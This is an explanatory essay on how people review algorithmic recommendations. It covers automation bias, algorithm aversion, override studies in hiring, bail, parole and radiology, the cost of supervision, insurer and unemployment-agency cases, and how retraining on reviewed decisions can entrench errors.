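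Sánchez points out that wrong suggestions were far more common in the study than in real systems and that no patient depended on the readings. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Radiologists might look harder at a real patient's mammogram. But the frequent errors in the study should have made them more suspicious, so they might accept a rare error even more readily in practice.

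*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) does include a baseline. Nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without AI. On the scans where the AI reported false findings, inexperienced readers correctly rated 63% as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on 30 readings, so the exact size of each change is uncertain. The drop among inexperienced readers still fits the narrow definition of over-reliance, because they had done better alone.

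In an even smaller experiment, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), clinicians judged whether children had autism, using a tool that was sometimes wrong. When the tool was wrong, fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time and trainees 0%. Such results are easy to overstate, because the published percentages imply that the trainees' figure comes from four decisions.

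### Better advice and less effort

Reviewers may be less likely to catch an algorithm's errors when the algorithm is good. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who can either follow the algorithm or check a candidate carefully, which takes effort but always gives her the right answer. Suppose the effort is as bad for her as a 10% chance of a wrong decision. She will then check only if the algorithm puts the candidate's probability of being suitable between 10% and 90%. Outside that range, the risk of error is too small to justify the effort.

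A more accurate algorithm gives more estimates outside that range, so she checks fewer candidates. If half of all candidates are suitable, the model's formulas give these results:

| Accuracy of the algorithm alone | Candidates she checks | Wrong final decisions per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 100 |
| 85% | 49% | 159 |
| 95% | 16% | 95 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

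Improving the algorithm from 75% to 85% makes the final decisions worse, because she misses more errors among the candidates she no longer checks.

Dell'Acqua tested this idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. He asked them to select candidates for mathematical ability alone, and built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters had no AI. The others had AI advice that was 75% accurate, 85% accurate or perfect, and they knew how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and he measured the recruiters' decisions on the remaining 32. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

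Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent more time on each application than those with the 85% algorithm, and were less likely to follow the advice. They also scored significantly better on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. When decisions were counted only as right or wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the published regressions that recruiters were right in 72.3% of cases without AI, 75.4% with the weaker algorithm and 74.4% with the better one. The better algorithm alone would have been right in 85%. For their accuracy to be more than ten points lower, recruiters must have rejected at least one in eight of its correct recommendations, so they were not following it blindly. The model assumes that checking always gives the right answer, and the recruiters' accuracy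 was far below that.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that good advice reduces effort than that a company should buy a worse algorithm. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the weaker algorithm, but worse with the stronger one.

### Doctors and faulty language models

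Language models write fluently, which may make their errors more convincing. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. One group received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions. The course did not prevent this harm. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

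In another experiment in the review, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice but told some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice reduced both groups' accuracy to a similar extent, so its coming from a machine may not be the main problem.

Asking reviewers how much they trust a system may not show an organisation whether they are at risk of accepting wrong recommendations. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study that recorded both trust and decisions among 59 nurses and nine physicians. Each participant judged 21 fictional cases with advice from a language model, which was deliberately wrong in 11 of them. On a trust scale from 1 to 7, participants rated wrong recommendations an average of 0.77 points lower than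 correct ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748).

After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and lost points if they had accepted a wrong one. This did not make them noticeably more careful. Of 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation, and participants accepted 51% of the later ones, although the later cases may have been harder.

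Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether participants were more likely to reject the particular recommendations they distrusted, so their results do not show that trust is irrelevant to acceptance. They also did not measure how many cases participants could have solved alone. Most participants were nurses, for whom diagnosis may not be a usual task, so some of the accepted errors were probably not over-reliance in the narrow sense. Still, a manager who saw the lower trust ratings for bad advice might have concluded that staff were rejecting it, when they accepted half of it.

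### Reviewers who resisted

Green's exception to the poor record of human oversight was the staff who screened calls about child neglect in Allegheny County. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied them in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. A technical fault had made the county's software display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The fault was an accident, so nobody had designed the errors to be easy or hard to spot. The result shows that the workers could tell some wrong scores from right ones in their ordinary work, though not that they caught every error.

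Dermatologists in an online experiment resisted AI advice even more strongly, rarely changing their answers when the AI disagreed, whether it was right or wrong. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists each classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, first alone and then with AI advice. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). The advice therefore corrected 139 answers and made 82 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 57 in 5,352, or about 1%.

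In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 family doctors diagnosed skin lesions with a fictitious AI tool. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 74% to 87%, but when the advice was wrong, only 10% of the doctors disagreed with it.

Expertise most likely explains why some people resisted wrong recommendations on the skin images. The dermatologists had 15 years of experience on average, and among the family doctors, those who knew some dermatology were better at rejecting wrong advice. Experience also helped the radiologists with mammograms and brain scans. It can also be a disadvantage, because more experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI in general, and Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters lost accuracy by departing from good advice.

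The call workers had another advantage in that they had heard what the caller said about the child, while the algorithm worked from administrative records. A radiologist who looks at the same image as the AI has no separate source of information. The loan officer in the opening example has one if she opens the applicant's bank statements.

Stakes may also matter. The call workers were deciding about real children, whereas the radiologists' ratings in the mammogram experiment affected nobody. But the dermatologists resisted wrong advice even though their answers affected nobody either, so low stakes alone cannot explain why people accept it. None of these studies varied information, experience and stakes separately, so an organisation cannot combine their results to predict how its own reviewers will behave.

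### Explanations, confidence scores and deciding first

Designers often respond to over-reliance by having the system explain its recommendations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported that these features made the output easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate, and 22 reported that the format mattered, with some formats increasing mental effort or causing over-reliance. At least seven studies must have reported both findings. The counts don't show how large the effects were, or whether diagnoses became more accurate because people caught more errors.

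An explanation can prevent over-reliance only if it helps the reviewer see that the recommendation is wrong. Sánchez warns that many explanations are approximations made after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory accounts of the same prediction. Such an explanation can be persuasive but useless for checking the recommendation. Telling the loan officer that "missed payments" contributed most to the score would make the refusal look more justified. If the screen also showed the name, address and date of birth on the credit record, she could see at a glance that it belonged to somebody else.

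Dratsch suggests in RSNA's release that systems should show how confident they are in each output. This helps if the system is less confident when it is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and that reviewers catch 40% of these, or 20. The bank then adds a confidence label, which marks 30 of the errors as low confidence and 20 as high confidence. Reviewers now catch 60% of the first group (18) but only 10% of the second (2), so they still catch 20 in total. A test limited to low-confidence cases would show a clear improvement, even though just as many errors reached customers as before.

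Reviewers can also record their own decision before they see the algorithm's recommendation. If the officer had written down "grant" before she saw the score, the recommendation to refuse would have surprised her, and she might have looked at the missed payments more critically. But people who decide first also resist correct advice, as in Fogliato's experiment. The results for the dermatologists fit this pattern, since they decided first and then ignored nearly all the advice that would have corrected them. Deciding first does not always protect people from wrong advice either. The family doctors made a diagnosis before they saw the advice, and most of them still went along with it when it was wrong.

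A bank could limit the extra work by asking officers for a first decision only where accepting a wrong recommendation would do the most damage. Wrongly refusing a small loan does little damage, since the bank loses a modest profit and the applicant can go elsewhere. When somebody's home depends on a mortgage, five more minutes of an officer's time may be worthwhile.

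## When reviewers reject correct recommendations

Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation. Suppose the loan officer calls the credit agency, learns that the missed payments belong to a stranger, and grants the loan. A week later, the model recommends refusing another applicant because of missed payments. She assumes the software has confused two people again and grants this loan too, but this time the missed payments are the applicant's own, and he defaults.

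Some reviewers override because they want a different result from the one the organisation wants. Others share its goal but may override because they have seen the algorithm err, have information it lacks, or give too much weight to a vivid detail. *Human vs Machine*, an essay from the British innovation foundation Nesta, illustrates the last two reasons with an imaginary social worker, Molly, who decides which calls about children need investigation. In one case, the tool rates a child who has missed a week of school as low risk. Molly phones the mother, who behaves so erratically that Molly suspects psychosis and escalates the case. In another, a neighbour reports shouting and crying, and the tool again gives a low rating. Molly escalates because a colleague told her that morning about a child who died after staff dismissed similar reports. Both decisions would look the same in an override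 log.

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), a series of experiments in which people chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, chose it less often than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Nesta suggests giving staff some control over an algorithm, because people use algorithms more if they can modify them even slightly. That may reduce aversion, but it could also lead staff to accept more of the algorithm's wrong recommendations.

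### Why only new information can be expected to help

Suppose the bank tested its model on 10,000 applications and found 500 errors, a rate of 5%. When the officer discovers one more, the estimated error rate rises from 5% to 5.01%, so she has hardly any more reason to doubt the next recommendation. An error is more useful if she can find its cause. If she learns that the software matches credit records by name alone, she has a good reason to check other applicants with common names.

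The colleague's story gives Molly even less evidence. A tool fitted to thousands of past cases may already reflect how often reports of shouting precede serious harm, and one more death barely changes that frequency. The mother's behaviour on the phone, however, is information about this child that the tool doesn't have. A reviewer who weighed such information correctly would do at least as well, on average, as the algorithm, but she may weigh it wrongly. Several organisations have data on how often such information leads to better decisions.

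### Hiring managers and merchants

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that recruited for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they preferred. The companies cared about how long people stayed, because they paid for weeks of training and the typical worker left after 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%, so its ratings were informative.

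Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant while someone with a better colour rating went unhired. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible, since a manager with only green applicants cannot make any. The 445 managers made 22% of possible exceptions on average. An exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) went with stays that were 6% to 7% shorter. If managers had departed from the test only when they knew better, those who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer.

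The study was observational, and its data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions could be cases where every green applicant had declined. But the result held among groups of applicants with at least as many greens as vacancies. Hoffman and colleagues also looked at people whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. People hired at the second attempt may have been the best of those passed over, in which case these comparisons overstate the harm done by exceptions.

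Output per hour, recorded for about a quarter of hires, showed no sign that the managers had given up longer stays to get more productive workers. The managers may also have had little information to guide them. They interviewed people for simple jobs and generally did not supervise them afterwards, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that discretion may be more valuable in skilled work.

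A company that bans all overrides because they reduce profit on average may lose some that are profitable. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool's stock recommendations. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. The losses came from mature and declining products, but the merchants did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing. This is probably because a new part has little sales history for the tool to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it.

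### Bail judges who beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm recommended release or detention based on the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended for release and released 54% of those it recommended for detention.

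A lenient judge releases riskier defendants, so a high rate of misconduct among those she releases does not prove that she predicts badly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if she had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, even if she preferred a different cut-off.

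Selective labels complicate the comparison, because nobody knows what the people a judge detained would have done if released. The court's rota partly solved this problem. It assigned judges almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so strict and lenient judges saw similar people. Angelova and colleagues plotted misconduct against release rates across judges and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody. They repeated this for defendants below each of several risk-score cutoffs, which gave them the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

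Judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, though this figure is much less certain (95% confidence interval about 41% to 97%). The journal version, published in 2025, has the same main results.

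To find out what distinguished the better judges, the researchers separated those who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest:

| | Judges very likely to do worse | Other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct compared with the algorithm | 3.5 points higher | 1.5 points lower |
| Change in release rate after a shocking case | 5.6 points lower | No clear change |
| Factors they rated as more important in a survey | Demographic factors such as race | Mental health, substance abuse, financial resources |

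Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in nearly the same way, so the difference probably lay in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little. After a shocking case, in which a defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent crime such as homicide, they detained more unrelated, low-risk defendants over the following shifts, with no detectable improvement in misconduct. Release rates returned to normal by the fourth shift. Like Molly's colleague's story, the event was vivid but almost useless for predicting the next case.

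The better judges and the rest overrode the algorithm about equally often and did not differ in years of experience. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Overriding more often was therefore associated with worse results among hiring managers, but it was not related to skill among judges. The override rate can also change with little effect on the quality of decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, yet misconduct barely changed.

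A court that wanted to let only its good judges override the algorithm might struggle to identify them. Judges' results in the first half of their cases did predict their results in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck. But each judge had only about 610 cases, of which around 500 ended in release. In a group of that size, chance alone can move a misconduct rate of 16% by about three points either way, which is more than the average harm from overrides. Angelova and colleagues therefore trust their estimate of how many judges beat the algorithm more than their estimate for any one judge. A bank whose officers each override a few dozen recommendations a year would know even less about each officer.

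### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole officers seem to have done better, at least when they were stricter than the algorithm. In Georgia, the algorithm gave people leaving prison a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined whether it recommended standard, high or specialised supervision. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) analysed 8,352 people with scores near the points where the recommendation changed. Within three years, police had rearrested 55% of the 1,254 people for whom officers chose stricter supervision than recommended, 63% of the 941 for whom they chose more lenient supervision, and 62% of those for whom they followed the recommendation.

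These raw rates compare different kinds of people, so Assamidanov and Powell used what they describe as the random assignment of officers to estimate the effect of the overrides themselves. Stricter overrides reduced reoffending, and lenient ones had no significant effect. They conclude that both can be worthwhile, because lenient overrides save staff time without increasing crime. Powell works for the department that employs the officers.

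Closer supervision might have reduced reoffending for anyone who received it, so the result does not show that officers knew whom to supervise more closely. To credit their judgement, the department would need to compare the people the officers chose with an equal number chosen by score or by lot. The lenient overrides may also have caused some harm that the data could not detect.

### How radiologists combined AI predictions with their own readings

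The dermatologists described earlier rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) investigates why experts get so little from good advice. Professional radiologists assessed X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without contextual information that the AI lacked, such as the patient's clinical history. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not.

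Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both were based on much of the same evidence.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Suppose 20% of similar patients have a certain condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI predicts 5%, or 1 to 19. The radiologist notices a faint shadow, which on its own would multiply the odds of disease by four. If the AI's prediction didn't reflect the shadow at all, she should multiply its odds by four, to 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%. But the AI has analysed the same image, and its 5% already reflects part of what she sees. If accounting for the rest only doubles the odds, the correct probability is 9.5%.

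Suppose she counts the shadow in full and gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight. The prediction should divide her initial odds by 4.75. Evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, so at half weight she divides them by only the square root of 4.75, about 2.2, and arrives at a probability of 31%. If the hospital orders further tests above 20%, she will order them against the AI's correct advice. She could make both errors without disliking algorithms or having seen this one fail. Telling her to trust the AI more would address only the underweighting, because she would still count the shadow twice.

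Unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, Agarwal and colleagues favour giving each case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. The hospital could then use the AI where it is likely to be more accurate, and a radiologist where the patient's history matters most. This would also save radiologists the time they spend on readings they do not improve.

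This depends on predicting which of the two will do better on a given case, which a hospital may be unable to do for rare conditions. The second-reader arrangement that Berger and colleagues tested is another way to avoid the problem, because nobody has to decide how much weight to give an AI's prediction.

### Advice that fits what reviewers already believe

Reviewers may also accept advice that matches their beliefs and reject advice that does not. Public administration researchers call this selective adherence, particularly when the belief is a stereotype. A loan officer who considers self-employed people unreliable might accept every recommendation to refuse them but look for reasons to override the same recommendation for a salaried applicant, and her total override rate could still look ordinary.

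Reviewers are sometimes right to trust a recommendation more when it agrees with what they already believe. An officer who has read the bank statements should find a recommendation more credible if they support it. Reviewers go wrong when they rely on a belief that is irrelevant to the case or already reflected in the score.

Experiments have had mixed results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested selective adherence twice in the Netherlands. In an experiment with 904 participants, people followed advice more often when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear in a version with 1,345 civil servants, run shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suggest that the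 scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between the officials and the earlier participants.

Real bail decisions provide some evidence. After a shocking case, the release rate for non-white defendants fell by 10 percentage points, and the effect was strongest for people who resembled those usually arrested for serious violence. This looks like selective adherence, although Angelova and colleagues designed the analysis to study overreaction to vivid events. Overrides did not always widen racial gaps, since about a third of judges had smaller gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. Judges who predicted misconduct better also tended to be fairer.

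An organisation can look for signs of prejudice by comparing how often reviewers override recommendations for different groups at the same score, although a difference alone does not prove prejudice.

### The argument for discretion

Even if most overrides make decisions worse, *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason not to forbid them, drawn from the sociologist Michel Crozier. He studied a French state monopoly whose rules were meant to govern everything its factories did. The rules could not cover when a machine would break down or how to mend it, so the maintenance workers, who knew both, gained power that no rule had given them. Crozier concluded that strict rules move discretion to the places where uncertainty remains, rather than eliminating it.

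Pääkkönen and colleagues likewise argue that developers can retrain an algorithm after a mistake, but that the algorithm cannot recognise, when it makes a decision, an important feature of the case that its data never included. Organisations should identify where such cases arise and give people room to judge them. Unchecked errors can be expensive. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention pricing algorithms that listed a textbook at $23 million and thousands of other products at a penny. The penny prices cost some small sellers up to £100,000. Almost anyone who looked at these prices would have stopped them.

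People who are allowed to override recommendations in unusual cases will also override them in ordinary ones. Suppose a company's staff make 1,000 overrides, of which 995 lose €400 each and five prevent disasters that would have cost €60,000 each. The losses come to €398,000 and the savings to €300,000, so banning overrides would save the company €98,000. If it could permit only the five good ones, it would save another €300,000.

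A small sample would not settle the matter. In a study of 100 such overrides, there is a 61% chance that none of the five kinds of disaster would appear, and the company would then estimate a loss of €400 per override. If each disaster would have cost €100,000, overriding would save the company €102,000 in total, but the study would most likely still show the €400 loss. The hiring and bail results are therefore strong evidence about routine overrides, but much weaker about rare ones with extreme consequences. Defenders of discretion still need to show that such cases exist, that reviewers catch them, and how much harm this prevents.

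An organisation deciding whether to restrict overrides needs to know what would have happened without each one. A retailer can stock a part in some shops and not in others, while a court or bank has to find comparable cases that were decided differently. Reviewers should also record, before the outcome is known, which fact led them to reject the recommendation. The organisation can then check whether the fact was true and whether the algorithm already used it. It can also test statistically whether reviewers' decisions contain information missing from the algorithm's inputs.

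If the gains from overrides come mainly from a recognisable class of cases, such as growing products, the organisation can allow overrides there and restrict them elsewhere. If the gains depend on who decides, it can give more discretion to people whose results stay good over many cases. If they come only from rare emergencies, it can let anyone stop a decision but require a second person to approve the alternative. A reviewer could then immediately hold back a textbook priced at $23 million, while a loan officer who suspects another mix-up would have to show a colleague the evidence.

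## How workload, incentives and time change the review

A loan officer with a full queue may not have time to show a colleague the evidence. She could pass a test in which the bank gave her 20 minutes for each file, then miss the same kind of error under her normal workload, although neither she nor the model has changed. How she reviews depends on the time she has for each case, the consequences she faces for disagreeing with the model, and who takes the blame when a decision goes wrong. A review that works in its first month may also no longer work a year later.

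### Eight minutes or 48 seconds

Suppose the officer has 400 minutes a day for reviewing. With 50 applications, she has eight minutes for each, which is enough to open the bank statements. With 500, she has 48 seconds for each, which is about enough to read the score and the main reasons for it.

She could instead read 50 of the 500 properly and approve the other recommendations unread. Suppose the model is wrong in 5% of cases, and she catches 70% of the errors in the files she reads properly:

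| Per day | 50 applications | 500 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2.5 | 25 |
| Errors she catches | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Errors she misses | 0.75 | 23.25 |

The workload grows tenfold and the missed errors grow 31-fold, because she has no time to catch more than before. A test that gave her eight minutes per file would correctly show that she catches 70% of errors, but in daily use she would catch 7%. She could do better by choosing the files most likely to contain an error if she had a way to recognise them, but the score looks no different when the software has confused two people with the same name.

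### What supervision costs as decisions multiply

Could the bank simply hire more officers? In Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017), Juan Mateos-Garcia sets out an economic model of when it pays to have people check an algorithm. Let *a* be the algorithm's accuracy, *r* the reward for a correct decision, *p* the penalty for a wrong one, *k* the share of decisions that a supervisor checks, and *c* the cost of this checking per decision. Supervision is worthwhile if

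(*r* + *p*)(1 − *a*)*k* > *c*.

Correcting an error gains the organisation both the reward and the penalty it avoids, which is why the formula adds the two.

Suppose a correct decision is worth €20 to the bank, a wrong one costs it €80, and the model is right in 95% of cases. Checking every application then gains €100 × 0.05, or €5 per application. If an officer costs €30 an hour, an eight-minute check costs €4, so it pays. If the model improves to 97%, the gain falls to €3 and the check no longer pays, although 3% of applicants would still get a wrong decision.

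The formula assumes that supervisors correct every error in the cases they check, which Mateos-Garcia acknowledges is unrealistic. An officer who catches 70% of errors gains the bank €3.50 per application, less than the €4 she costs. A 48-second check costs 40 cents and pays for itself if it catches 8% of errors. The bank could therefore profit from a review that misses nine errors in ten, but it could not honestly describe it to applicants as a safeguard.

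Higher volume makes the problem worse because data scientists can apply one improvement to an algorithm across millions of decisions, while supervisors have to check decisions one at a time. At 50 files a day and 220 working days a year, the bank would need about 91 officers to check a million applications and 909 to check ten million. Mateos-Garcia concludes that supervision will take up most of the organisation's labour bill as automated decisions multiply. He also expects accuracy to fall with growth, because the algorithm meets stranger cases and more people try to game it, but this is a prior belief that he does not test. Together, rising costs and falling accuracy limit how many decisions an organisation can profitably automate.

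He reaches this limit by holding *k* constant. An organisation that does not want to hire can keep *k* at 100% on paper by shortening each check.

### Mass approval at a health insurer

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 on how briefly doctors checked claims at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PxDx, checks whether each test or procedure is on the list that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said that when it was not, a company doctor signed the denial as part of a batch, without opening the patient's file.

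According to internal documents seen by the reporters, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in that time, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed, or more than 2,400 working days at eight minutes per claim. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had handled.

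The economics resemble those Mateos-Garcia describes. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims had been cheaper. Once a denial cost almost nothing, small claims were worth rejecting. Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce over 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. It expected only 5% of patients to appeal against PxDx denials, so it would seldom hear about the wrong ones.

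Cigna disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", that it was wrong to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, and that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings. It added that PxDx does not deny anyone care, because patients have already had the treatment when it is used. In a lawsuit that patients brought in 2023, Cigna (2025) denies that it broke the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

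The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue, but at that stage a judge generally has to treat the plaintiffs' allegations as true. Courthouse News reports that the judge considered a review in which a medical director merely "pushes the button" to conflict with the wording of the insurance plan. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue their complaints about PxDx because they had no evidence against a Cigna doctor's statement that the system had not handled their claims. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the remaining plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent three million members.

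The court has therefore not yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims properly. The internal figures, if accurate, show how fast the doctors worked but not how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

### False fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraudulent benefit claims. The agency later re-examined the fraud findings and concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by MiDAS alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part.

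Nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud got through even though a person was involved. The lower error rate does not prove that staff halved the errors, since they may have handled different kinds of cases. "Some part" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a click. Claimants sued, alleging that the state had taken their money without a fair hearing, and in 2022 the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

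### The price of disagreeing

A reviewer with plenty of time may still find it easier to agree with an algorithm than to override it. Judges in Kentucky had to state a reason when they overrode a recommendation to release a defendant, but not when they followed it. In Allegheny County, call workers needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides.

Suppose the bank considers both kinds of error equally bad. An officer who shares its goals should then override whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. But her manager questions her about every override that goes badly, and puts the errors she accepts down to the model. She expects one unit of trouble from accepting a wrong recommendation and three units from rejecting a correct one. Writing a justification is worth another 0.4 units to avoid. If *q* is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, she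 will override only when

*q* > 3(1 − *q*) + 0.4,

which means when *q* is above 0.85. She will accept a recommendation that she believes has an 80% chance of being wrong. This looks like over-reliance from the outside, but she has judged the case well, and teaching her about the model's weaknesses would change nothing. In an anonymous test with no justifications to write, she would override at 50%, so the test would overstate what she catches at work.

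Speed targets have a similar effect, because a reviewer who stops to investigate falls behind her colleagues. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the business adviser Dan Leiva argues that no reviewer will object unless she has the authority to do so without a penalty. He offers no data, but the officer's calculation shows how even a mild penalty could deter justified objections.

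The bank should keep asking officers for their reasons when they override, because it needs those reasons to learn which overrides are worth having. It can also ask for reasons for some acceptances. In the earlier example, officers made 90 overrides and 910 acceptances in 1,000 cases. If officers had to give a short reason for one in ten acceptances, chosen at random, they would write 91 more notes, and clicking "accept" would no longer be a sure way to avoid writing one.

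### Blame without control

In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish called a related problem the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, despite having little control over what the system did. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

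The wrongful arrest in Detroit only partly fits this description, because a detective can investigate a match further before making an arrest. At Cigna, a doctor's name was on the denial letter, but if the former employees are right, that doctor had not seen the file or chosen the list that led to the denial.

Blame improves decisions only if the person who fears it can act on the errors. An officer who finds that a file includes a stranger's missed payments needs to be able to delay the decision, correct the record and get somebody to fix the software. If she can't do any of these, holding her responsible for the outcome will mainly teach her to protect herself. How she does that depends on which decisions she could be blamed for. In Albright's account of Kentucky, judges became more lenient when the legislature's recommendation shielded them from blame.

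### When reviewed decisions train the next model

A bank that updates its model can pass its officers' habits on to the algorithm. Repayment takes years to observe, but the officers' final decisions are available at once, so the bank may be tempted to train its next model on those decisions. The training data then contain every wrong recommendation the officers accepted and every correct one they rejected.

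In this example, the officers review the same 1,000 ordinary applications as before, of which they would get 800 right on their own. Each new model learns to reproduce the final decisions from the previous round. The officers still accept 60% of the correct recommendations on applications they would otherwise get wrong, and reject 30% of the wrong recommendations on applications they would otherwise get right.

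| Model | Right alone | Final decisions right | Final decisions that match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 850 | 820 | 910 |
| Trained on the first round of decisions | 820 | 805 | 943 |
| Trained on the second round | 805 | 798 | 964 |

Agreement rises from 91% to 96% even though both the model and the final decisions have become less accurate. A manager might misread the rise as a sign that experienced staff have come to trust the model. Disagreements become rarer because each new model repeats both the errors that officers let through last time and the errors they introduced. If officers accepted every recommendation, the new model would copy the old one, agreement would reach 100% and accuracy would stay at 85%. The speed of the effect will differ in practice because real models copy decisions imperfectly and reviewers' habits change. The bank can avoid the effect by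 training on repayments instead of officers' decisions, although it faces the problem of selective labels, since it has no repayment data for the applicants it refused.

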